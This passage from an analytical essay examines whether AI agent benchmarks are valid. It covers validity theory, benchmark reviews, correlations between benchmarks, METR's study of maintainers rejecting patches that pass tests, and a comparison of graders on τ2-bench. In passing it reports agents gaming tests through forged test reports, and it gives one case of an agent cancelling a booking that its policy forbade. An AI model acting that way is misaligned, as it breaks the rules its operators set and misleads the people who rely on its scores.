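Most of the faults described so far are examples of Messick's second threat, which he divided into irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness. The SymPy task whose tests check two problems missing from its description has irrelevant difficulty. Forged test reports, copied solutions and remembered fixes are forms of irrelevant easiness.

Validity theory therefore covers bugs rather than offering a rival explanation. OpenAI's audits and BenchJack's attacks are both validity research, whatever they are called. Someone who says a benchmark "lacks construct validity" hasn't chosen between the bug explanation and the measurement explanation, because the complaint could be about just a few bad tests.

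The two explanations differ on what remains after repairs. S − S\* reflects the part of the second threat that maintainers can remove. S\* − R reflects gaps in coverage and any irrelevant influence that survives repair, such as an agent's familiarity with Django.

Fixing one threat can also worsen the other. The detailed instructions in SWE-bench Pro, for example, reduce irrelevant difficulty at the cost of coverage.

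### The argument reaches AI

Deborah Raji and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in their 2021 paper *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They argue that a benchmark can't stand for ability in general, because it is a particular dataset and metric that people chose. They call the "general purpose" framing "ultimately dangerous and deceptive" because it misdirects research and hides the subjective choices in the data (quoted in Roig, 2025, *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*).

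In the same year, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach published *Measurement and Fairness*. According to Caban's *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), Jacobs and Wallach showed that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than their stated target.

Wallach and another group of colleagues later proposed a method for finding where such a mismatch arises. Branford and Kraft (2026) explain in *The Benchmark Trap* that the method separates the background concept (everything that different people mean by a term), the systematized concept (one explicit definition chosen for a purpose), the instrument, and the resulting measurements.

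For software engineering, the background concept includes fixing bugs, deciding what to build, and talking a customer out of a bad idea. A systematized concept might be "resolving well-described issues in popular Python projects". SWE-bench is an instrument for measuring that, and a score of 80.9% is a measurement. Narrowing the concept this way excludes most of an engineer's job before anyone writes a test, so repairing the tests can't fix that omission. This is the most general form of the measurement explanation.

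### How often builders offer evidence

Bean and colleagues checked how well benchmark builders deal with these questions. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out papers that clearly didn't fit, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those papers and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each benchmark, they recorded what it was supposed to measure, how its tasks were chosen and scored, and what its builders concluded.

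| Question | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Do the authors define what they want to measure? | 78.2% |
| Do they offer evidence that the benchmark measures it? | 53.4% |
| Do they compare it with other benchmarks of similar abilities? | 35.2% |
| Do they compare it with a more realistic setting? | 31.2% |
| Do they use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models? | 16.0% |

The definitions were contested in 47.8% of cases, meaning that the term has several competing definitions or no clear one. About 59% of all the benchmarks had either a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

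The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes authors who merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better, which gives a reason to expect validity but doesn't test it. Some of the coding also required judgment. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The review is less informative about agents than about language models in general. It covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Caban examined 55 hand-picked papers specifically on agent evaluation. Of these, 26 had no measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance. The share across the field could be quite different, because five of the 55 had nothing to rate and the selection deliberately included known problem cases.

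### Can we put a number on validity?

Caban also proposes a formula for how problems at different stages of an evaluation combine:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ describes how closely the tasks match the intended capability. V₂ describes how closely simulated conditions, such as τ-bench's simulated customers, match real ones. V₃ describes how well the grading agrees with an independent reference. Each runs from 0 to 1. In Caban's example, an evaluation loses 30% of the "valid signal" at the first stage, 20% at the second and 25% at the third:

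0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42

At most 42% is left, although no single stage lost more than 30%.

Caban's three terms are different kinds of quantity, so it isn't clear what their product measures. V₁ is one minus the distance between two distributions of tasks, V₂ is a correlation between simulated and real outcomes, and V₃ is a coefficient of agreement between raters. Multiplying would work if all three were correlations between successive stages, the relationships were linear, and each stage added independent noise. The correlation between the start and the end would then be the product of the correlations at each step. Caban calls the formula "a conceptual bound rather than a proved theorem".

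The bound can fail. Suppose a company's work is half Python and half JavaScript, and a benchmark contains only Python tasks. Caban's definition gives V₁ a value of 0.5, so total validity can't exceed 0.5. But if every agent is equally good at both languages, the benchmark predicts performance on the company's work perfectly. How much a gap in coverage matters depends on how closely the missing skill correlates with the tested one, which the formula doesn't take into account.

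The problems get worse when Caban estimates V₁ for real benchmarks, by subtracting published error rates from 1.

| Benchmark | V₁ | Published figure behind it |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | 0.62 | A do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks |
| OSWorld | 0.72 | Broken tasks lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points |
| SWE-bench | 0.59 | Better tests changed the rank of 41% of agents |
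| WebArena | 0.97 | Grading errors distorted scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points |

The first row applies the airline figure to the retail tasks. The do-nothing agent passed only 6% of the retail tasks, which would make V₁ 0.94. The SWE-bench row counts changes in rank as lost validity. Yu and colleagues found that better tests lowered the top score on SWE-bench Verified by only 1.4 points, and the 41% comes from SWE-bench Lite. The formula also counts errors in either direction as losses, though the fault lowered scores in OSWorld and raised them in τ-bench, and opposite errors can partly cancel in an average.

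Caban doesn't calculate a total for any of these benchmarks, because V₃, the agreement between raters, is missing. Measuring it requires at least two raters, and τ-bench, OSWorld and SWE-bench each grade with a fixed rule. A fixed rule always gives the same answer the same grade, even when that grade is wrong. For example, a rule that checks for the word "Paris" will accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". Caban acknowledges that whether the rule checks the right thing is a separate question, which the model doesn't yet cover.

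The general warning is still reasonable, since several moderate faults can add up to a serious one. But 0.42 is an illustration, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the validity of agent benchmarks.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak version of the critique is that benchmarks lack evidence of validity, and the review of 445 benchmarks supports it well. The strong version is that there is no single agent capability to measure, so a better benchmark wouldn't help.

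Branford and Kraft go beyond the weak claim when they write that the lack of evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading". That doesn't follow, because missing evidence doesn't show that a score is wrong. A thermometer that nobody has calibrated may still be accurate. Missing evidence is still a good reason not to rely on a score for an important decision.

If the strong claim is true, an overall score depends on an arbitrary mix of skills. Suppose agent A completes 90% of coding tasks and 30% of customer-service tasks, while agent B completes 60% of each. They tie on a benchmark with equal numbers of both tasks. If 70% of the tasks are coding, A wins by 72% to 60%. If only 30% are coding, B wins by 60% to 48%. Which ranking is more correct depends on what work the agent will do.

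A score that combines unrelated things can still be useful. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to summarize a newborn's condition by adding up five signs that don't need to correlate with one another. So even the strong claim wouldn't rule out a sensible combined score, but somebody would have to justify what goes into it.

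The measurement explanation doesn't need the strong claim. A single agent capability could exist, and benchmarks could still test it only under easy conditions.

### Scores that rise and fall together

The main evidence against the strong claim is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compares how 17 benchmarks rank models and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73. Within a category such as math or coding, the median is 0.79, and between categories it is still 0.68. If coding and math were unrelated skills, the correlation between categories should be close to zero. Because of this agreement, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it presents as a single scale of general capability.

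*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result using factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain a pattern of correlations. One factor accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The paper presents this as evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

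Louis Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether benchmarks that resemble paid work measure a separate capability. The data cover twelve benchmarks, including four that resemble paid work: Terminal-Bench, two descendants of τ-bench, and GDPval, a set of professional tasks. Only 96 model configurations had scores on all twelve. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks share. Under a rule Zhu set in advance, the four work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

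Zhu then hid each of the four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the differences between models. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, so one number captures most of the pattern but probably not all of it. The improvement disappeared with another family of statistical methods, which predicted less well overall. Because the eleven always included the other three work benchmarks, the test doesn't show that an exam-style benchmark alone can predict how a model performs as an agent.

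*PACE* (2026) suggests that such predictions might work because fixing a bug in SWE-bench takes planning, writing code and checking it, and cheaper tests without tools or environments also measure those skills.

High correlations aren't inevitable, either. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of only 0.22 among benchmarks of how safely agents behave, and did not infer a common safety factor. The strong claim therefore looks overstated for capability, at least for the abilities that current benchmarks test.

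### Why the common factor doesn't settle the matter

Part of the agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged 4 to 16, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Similarly, Epoch AI points out that a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any benchmark. Louis Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting every score for release date reduced the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although with so few models the true reduction could be zero. A company usually chooses between models released within months of each other, and the main factor may be less helpful for that choice.

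More fundamentally, correlations can't show why benchmark scores move together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published around the release of Gemini 3, describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

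The difference matters for work that no benchmark covers. In the deep world, a model that improves on benchmarks should also improve at that work, while in the contingent world it improves only if somebody trained it for such work.

Epoch AI found a second, much smaller pattern in the scores, which hints that different skills don't automatically improve together. Models that showed the pattern most strongly did relatively well on agent benchmarks such as OSWorld, and relatively badly on vision and very hard math. The top five were all Claude models, which suggests that Anthropic's focus on agents had not automatically made its models exceptional at math. However, the pattern was only borderline significant, and the models are now more than a year old.

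Benchmarks can also agree because they use the same methods. Suppose two multiple-choice tests, one of knowledge and one of reasoning, rank models the same way. Models that know more may also reason better, or some models may just be better at multiple choice. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed making two comparisons, one between tests of the same concept that use different methods and one between tests of different concepts that use the same method.

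Desai and colleagues adapted this idea and ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks correlated about as strongly across the two categories as within them, so the benchmarks didn't distinguish reasoning from knowledge. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, having the same answer format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same concept did.

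One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks.

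All 56 of these benchmarks consist of single questions and answers, so nobody has yet shown the same effect for agents. But agent benchmarks also share a method, because most use self-contained tasks that a program can check. Their scores may correlate partly because they all measure skill at tasks in that form. A correlation between two such benchmarks can't show how well agents do work that comes in another form, because neither benchmark includes any.

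Finally, correlations reflect how agents rank, and scores can rank agents correctly while overstating how much real work they can do. If every agent completed exactly half as much real work as its score suggests, scores and real performance would correlate perfectly, but an agent that scores 80% would still fail at 60% of the work. The common factor is therefore a decent answer to the strong claim, but it doesn't rebut the measurement explanation.

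### Narrow scores for narrow claims

A benchmark's defender can also respond by making a narrower claim about what its scores show, since a benchmark can be valid for one claim but not for another. Bean and colleagues illustrate this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, despite likely contamination. They are less comfortable with its use as a test of logical reasoning, because solving the problems also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic.

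The equivalent claim for SWE-bench Verified would be that an agent in a given harness resolves a given share of well-described issues in popular Python projects, as judged by the developers' tests. This claim doesn't assume that a general agent capability exists or that the issues are a representative sample of engineering work. Bugs in the benchmark can still make the claim false, but that can be corrected by fixing them. For claims this narrow, bugs are close to the only validity problem.

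The validity critique doesn't apply to the narrow claim that a score measures performance on the benchmark's own tasks, but few readers of a score want to know only that. A company wants to know whether an agent can take over part of its work, and OpenAI uses scores in decisions about deployment. Anyone who uses a score for these purposes needs evidence that it predicts outcomes outside the benchmark.

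## What automatic graders leave out

For coding agents, one outcome that automatic graders leave out is whether a project's maintainers would accept the agent's change. SWE-bench's grader only runs tests, but maintainers read the code before they merge it (add it to the project). In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would reject code that passes the tests.

### METR's maintainer study

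METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; one works on Sphinx, a documentation generator; and one works on pytest. Their projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for these tasks, taken from Epoch AI's recorded runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 of the human developers' patches, all of which the projects had merged. They knew that humans had written some of the patches, but not which ones. The study follows up METR (2025), a smaller one in which METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks.

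The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when the issue was open. For each patch, the maintainer accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. METR made allowances for the agents. It removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones. But the maintainers didn't have the automatic checks that normally run on every proposed change.

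METR counted any patch that failed SWE-bench's tests as rejected. To check this assumption, it had the maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 tasks, and they found valid work for only one task. But the sample was small and not random, and OpenAI's audit found many tests in SWE-bench Verified that reject valid work. If maintainers would accept more of the failed patches than METR assumed, the true gap is smaller than METR reported.

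### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore measures agents against that baseline:

adjusted acceptance rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

For example, if maintainers accept an agent's work on 34% of tasks, the adjusted rate is 50%. The test score needs no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

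The agents passed the tests on about 56% of tasks, while maintainers accepted their work on about 21%, or 31% after adjusting for how strict maintainers are with human work. The average gap between test scores and acceptance rates was 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 points after it. METR concludes that, even with the adjustment, maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

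The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject acceptable patches equally often whether a human or an agent wrote them. That may not be true, since METR concedes that maintainers could have recognized some human patches or guessed from the style that other patches came from an AI. If they were more lenient with the human patches they recognized, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

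The baseline also rests on just 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. With a sample that small, the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would then be between about 18 and 30 points, which is large even at the low end.

To check whether the maintainers were just fussy about finishing touches, METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this threshold, but the agents' adjusted scores were still only about half of their test scores.

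### Is the gap growing?

METR also found that test scores had risen faster than acceptance rates, by 9.6 points a year after the adjustment, but it considers this weak evidence. The table shows why, with standard errors in parentheses. All rows except the second use adjusted rates.

| Patches included | Average gap, in points | Yearly growth of the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
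| All, without the adjustment | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only from models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in all three projects, but its growth depends on which models and projects are included.

Even if the gap between the share of tasks where an agent passes the tests and the share where maintainers would accept its patch is growing, passing patches aren't necessarily getting worse. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the patches that pass. The gap would be 16 points for an agent that passes the tests on 32% of tasks and 33 points for a later agent that passes on 66%, although the later agent's passing patches are just as good. The weakest and strongest models in the study had roughly these test scores, so a constant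 acceptance rate could explain the whole trend.

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* reanalyzes only the acceptance rates. It leaves out one model at a time and predicts that model's rate from the others. A flat line predicts the missing rates better than a rising one, with a squared error of 0.0100 compared with 0.0129. The post concludes that language models had not improved at programming for over a year.

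Five models are too few to support that conclusion. With so little data, a flat line can predict best even when the true trend is upward, because one unusual model can distort the estimated slope. GPT-5 may be such a model. METR found its code quality much weaker than that of the Claude models, so including it late in the series lowers the estimated slope. According to the post, nobody had measured acceptance rates as carefully for models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

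METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when the tests did the grading and 8 minutes when the maintainers did. GPT-5's fell from 39 minutes to 2 minutes. These estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, so METR had to extrapolate. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the study's researchers, thinks such gaps matter less than they seem to, because even a tenfold gap closes quickly if AI capabilities double every three to six months.

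### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

METR sorted the rejections into three main groups. In the first, the patch didn't fix the reported problem or contained bugs of its own. In the second, it broke other code in the project. In the third, the code worked but was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

Better tests could catch many of the faults in the first two groups, so those rejections belong largely to S − S\*, the part of the gap that repairs can remove. Rejections for poor code quality belong to S\* − R, because a patch can pass every possible test of what the program does and still be hard to read or maintain.

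All three groups contributed to the rejections, but not equally. The Decoder quotes METR as saying that "a meaningful chunk" were for basic functional errors. Simon Ritter of the software company Azul points out in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that breaking other code was rarely the reason.

The mix of failures also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional errors among its passing patches. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its unsuccessful patches now failed on quality alone instead of failing the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.

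Earlier audits suggest roughly how much of the gap better tests could close. Wang, Pradel and Liu, and later Yao and colleagues, estimated that wrong patches inflated SWE-bench Verified scores by about six points. That would be a quarter of METR's adjusted gap, or a sixth of the unadjusted one. The comparison is loose, since the audits covered other models and more projects, and maintainers may notice functional errors that extra tests miss. A patch rejected for a bug may also have been too poorly written to be accepted even with the bug fixed. Still, better tests alone seem unlikely to close the gap.

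METR does not conclude that agents can't write mergeable code, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. If so, companies could raise R, the share of real tasks an agent completes acceptably, without changing the model. But the published score would still overstate what the agent does without better prompting. METR adds that the gap makes it slightly less surprising that AI tools slowed developers in its early 2025 trial.

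### Turning reviewers' demands into grades

Some of what reviewers want can be tested. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects requests that reviewers made on real Python projects. In one case, a contributor to Pydantic, a data-checking library, added a feature in a way that changed a public interface. A reviewer objected because the change would break other people's programs. One test can check that the feature works, and another can check that the old interface still works.

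The team built 303 repair tasks around such requests, each with separate tests for the bug and for the reviewer's requirement. Four models produced 644 patches that passed the bug tests, but 221 of these (34%) failed the requirement tests, even though the models had received the requirement in writing.

The 34% is not a good estimate of how often this happens in ordinary work, because the team kept only tasks in which a natural fix could violate the requirement. The team also filtered out requests about style, naming and formatting, which are hard to test. The benchmark therefore covers requirements that fall between METR's categories, since they go beyond fixing the bug but can still be checked by a program.

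FrontierCode goes further and is designed to grade code quality itself. Its developer, Cognition, sells a coding agent called Devin and so has a commercial interest in the results. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Each project's maintainers wrote the grading criteria for their tasks and decided which failures were serious enough to block a merge. Tests and other programs check some criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

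In one task, the agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning a program prints. Some warnings run over several lines, and Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line but printed the others directly. The output is the same for now, so tests of it could not have caught the problem. But if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, the warnings will be split between two places. The maintainers made this a blocking criterion.

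When FrontierCode came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Version 2.0 followed in October with larger tasks and stricter criteria. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. The six models compared were within 8 points of one another on version 1.1 and 22 points apart on version 2.0. Because the tasks and the criteria changed together, we can't tell how much of the lower score and wider spread comes from the stricter criteria.

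These scores don't measure how many patches a maintainer would merge. A patch that clears every blocking criterion can still lose points for style, so the share of passing patches is at least as high as the score. The criteria are also a proxy for the maintainers' judgment, and neither Lu and colleagues nor Cognition reports a blind comparison with new merge decisions like the one METR did.

### Four ways to grade the same conversation

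Customer-service benchmarks have a similar problem with rules. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared four ways of grading agents on τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, worked on 90 airline and retail tasks under several conditions, producing 2,160 conversations.

The benchmark's native grader compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key. The second grader is a language model that reads the conversation and judges whether the agent succeeded, a method companies often use when they have no answer key. The third is the same model, also given the company's written policy. The fourth, a trace check, uses no model. It checks whether the task required a change to the database and whether the agent made one.

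In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a booking that the policy didn't allow anyone to cancel, and the agent canceled it anyway. The native grader failed the agent because the database was wrong. The model judge passed the exchange, which was polite and appeared successful. The trace check failed it and identified the error as a change that should not have happened.

To find out which grader was right more generally, two people labeled 120 of the conversations without seeing the automatic grades. They judged whether the agent handled the request correctly (task), whether it followed the policy (policy), and whether it changed the database when it should have and only then (commitment). The table shows how often each grader's verdict matched theirs, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations.

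| Grader | Task | Policy | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native grader | 82% | 65% | 76% |
| Model judge | 58% | 67% | 58% |
| Model judge with policy | 62% | 67% | 60% |
| Trace check | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Always answering "yes" | 57% | 69% | 56% |

The native grader did best on task and commitment. On the task question it was slightly too strict, failing 11% of conversations that people considered correct and passing 7% that they considered wrong. But on policy, no grader did better than assuming that the agent had always complied.

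The model judge was consistent but far too lenient. It gave the same verdict 98% of the time when it graded a conversation twice, yet it passed 92% of the conversations that the native grader failed. In the labeled sample, the agents made 11 forbidden changes to the database. The model judge passed all 11, even though it was given the policy, while the native grader and the trace check caught them all.

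A stronger judge only partly solved the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol passed six of the 11 forbidden changes. When it also received the policy, it caught all 11, but it failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered fully correct. The trace check failed only two of those 55. But the trace check can't evaluate what a change contains, so it passed 25 conversations in which the agent was right to change something but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time.

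People found the policy question hard too. The two labelers at first agreed on 65% of conversations. Agreement rose to 74% after they decided to judge only whether the outcome complied with the policy and to ignore missteps the agent had corrected. Im cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues in which 8% to 17% of database changes on the airline tasks broke the policy even when the final database was correct.

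Im and a colleague were the two labelers, so the labels are less independent than they could be. There were also only eleven forbidden changes, and the agents used models from April 2025. The results are better evidence about the graders than about how often current agents break rules.

### Repair or a change in what is measured

Richer grading counts as a repair if it checks something the benchmark already claims to measure. In τ2-bench, the agent receives the policy and is supposed to follow it, so a grader that misses violations lacks outcome validity. Catching those violations would be a repair, although Im's results suggest that nobody yet has a reliable way to do it. Adding tests for bugs that SWE-bench's tests miss is also a repair.

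Grading code quality on SWE-bench Verified would change what the benchmark measures. It is meant to test whether an agent resolves an issue, and a clumsy patch can do that, so even a perfect grader of issue resolution would pass it. The quality rejections in METR's study are therefore evidence for the measurement explanation only if the reader wants to know how often an agent's work is good enough to merge.

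Grading code quality means deliberately enforcing requirements that the task description doesn't mention. OpenAI's auditors counted tasks as faulty when the tests did this. Readability is arguably an implicit requirement, since every professional knows code should be readable. But enforcing an unwritten requirement is fair only if a competent newcomer could infer it from the project, and maintainers will disagree about which requirements meet that standard. FrontierCode deals with this by giving agents each project's general guidelines for tests and style while keeping the task descriptions short.

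FrontierCode suggests that a benchmark can capture at least part of code quality, which weakens the measurement explanation. But each task took more than 40 hours of a maintainer's time, and the grades depend on model judges and the tastes of particular maintainers. The standard itself is also uncertain, since METR's maintainers rejected 32% of patches that their own projects had merged.

A merge isn't proof of good work either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches that agents wrote to make programs faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. A grader that perfectly predicted maintainers' decisions would have approved all of these changes,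 including the ones that didn't work.

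## How benchmark tasks and conditions differ from real work

Even a perfect grader can judge only the work a benchmark contains. Benchmark tasks differ from real work in which jobs they cover, how clearly they state what to do, and whom the agent deals with. The agent also works with a fixed budget and harness, and it may recognize that it is being tested.

### Which jobs the tasks cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compares agent benchmarks with the US labor market. The researchers sampled 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks, because many tasks within a benchmark are nearly alike. A language model matched each sampled task to job families and work activities in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Two people checked 90 of the tasks, and their agreement with the model was about 90%.

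The tasks are concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which the team puts at 7.6% of US employment. Only 1.4% of the matches were to management, 0.7% to architecture and engineering, and 0.3% to legal work. The team estimates that 88% of management work is digital, as is about 70% of the work in the other two fields, so physical work doesn't explain their small shares. Getting information and working with computers are by far the most common activities in the tasks. Very few tasks involve dealing with other people, although most jobs do.

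Wang and colleagues think builders favor fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check. This explanation fits the pattern, but they didn't test it.

Coverage figures depend heavily on how researchers count. In this study, 85.4% of the activity categories had at least one task. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) mapped 452 public benchmarks, including ordinary exams, and found that they cover only 24 of O\*NET's 41 activities. The other 17 are physical or managerial. Even the count of 24 is generous, because it treats MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, as covering "Assisting and Caring for Others".

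How much these gaps matter depends on whether skill at the tested work carries over to untested work. Correlations between benchmarks can't show whether it does for activities that no benchmark includes.

### How clearly the task says what to do

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is meant to cover far more of the economy. Its tasks come from projects that professionals had already completed, often over days or weeks, in 55 fields from tax to architecture. Each task still had to have a result that could be checked against something definite. The guidelines rule out "Design an RPG game with monsters" because nothing determines whether the result is right. They allow a request to reproduce a particular existing game with a particular program, because a script can compare the copy with the original, although a client is much more likely to want a new game designed.

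Real requests can also contain bad advice, as when someone misdiagnoses a problem and asks for the wrong fix. *XYEval* (2026) added misleading suggestions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and τ²-bench, and compared five models' scores with and without them. Scores fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 90.0% to 75.5% on SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5.5 from 89.1% to 68.8% on τ²-bench. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which gained 1.5 points on SWE-bench Pro.

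This is good evidence that clean instructions raise scores, because the underlying tasks stay the same. It doesn't show by how much relative to real work, where most requests presumably don't contain a trap. If one request in five contained one, Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Verified would fall by about 3 points rather than 14.5.

*ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) uses short requests and messy workspaces in 100 everyday tasks based on more than 10 million user requests. The agent may have to find what it needs among emails, calendar exports, receipts and spreadsheets, including competing sources. According to *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), 51% of failures involved leaving out information, and in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected it. The agents could search well enough, but they often misjudged what the person would want to know.

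Koc (2026) explains in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that the benchmark's tasks come from what people already ask AI systems to do. The requests are therefore realistic, but people may not ask for work they expect an agent to get wrong.

### Simulated customers and real ones

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested how much the choice of that model affects results by keeping GPT-4o as the agent and changing the customer. On the 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the agent stayed the same, the nearly 9-point difference can't reflect a change in its ability. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at explaining the customer's request, or it may have seen the benchmark in training, but the researchers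 couldn't separate the two explanations.

The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer on 18 of the tasks. They chose these by running every task five times with a simulated customer and picking three tasks from each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five. The success rate with the simulated customer was therefore 50% by design. With American participants, the success rate was 45.2%.

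The averages are close only because larger errors partly canceled out. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never passed with the simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed three times out of five. Across the six levels, from zero to five passes, the typical gap between simulated and human results was 15.1 percentage points. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation makes agents look too weak on the hardest tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones.

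The first half of that conclusion is less certain than the second. The team used the same five runs to pick the tasks and to measure simulated success. An agent that passes a task 30.8% of the time will fail all five runs about 16% of the time (0.692⁵), so some tasks probably ended up in the lowest group through bad luck. A fresh set of simulated runs would have included passes on some of them too. Such luck is less likely to explain the fall from 60% to 39.0%, though that level also contained only three tasks.

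Results also differed between groups of customers. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 participants. A single simulated customer can't give the right score for both groups. Differences between countries were smaller and could be due to chance.

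These participants were acting out written instructions rather than returning something they had bought. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer agents may cope better with unusual phrasing. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) makes the same substitution on τ-bench while keeping the agent and grader fixed, and notes that its tasks include the benchmark's faulty ones.

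Simulated users are spreading to programming benchmarks. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) lists SWE-DIVE, in which a simulated user responds to the agent's replies and code changes, and SWE-Together, which reconstructs developers' sessions. Such benchmarks don't have to put everything into the first prompt, but their scores depend on how realistic the simulated developer is. Better grading won't fix an unrealistic conversation because, as Caban points out, raters can agree perfectly about a distorted one.

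### Budget and harness

A benchmark also fixes how long an agent can work and what software it can use. Agents' Last Exam stops runs after five hours, although this limit cut off only 3.8% of them. A run by a leading agent costs $3 to $10 on average. A company with a valuable project could spend far more, or let the agent ask a question and wait for the answer.

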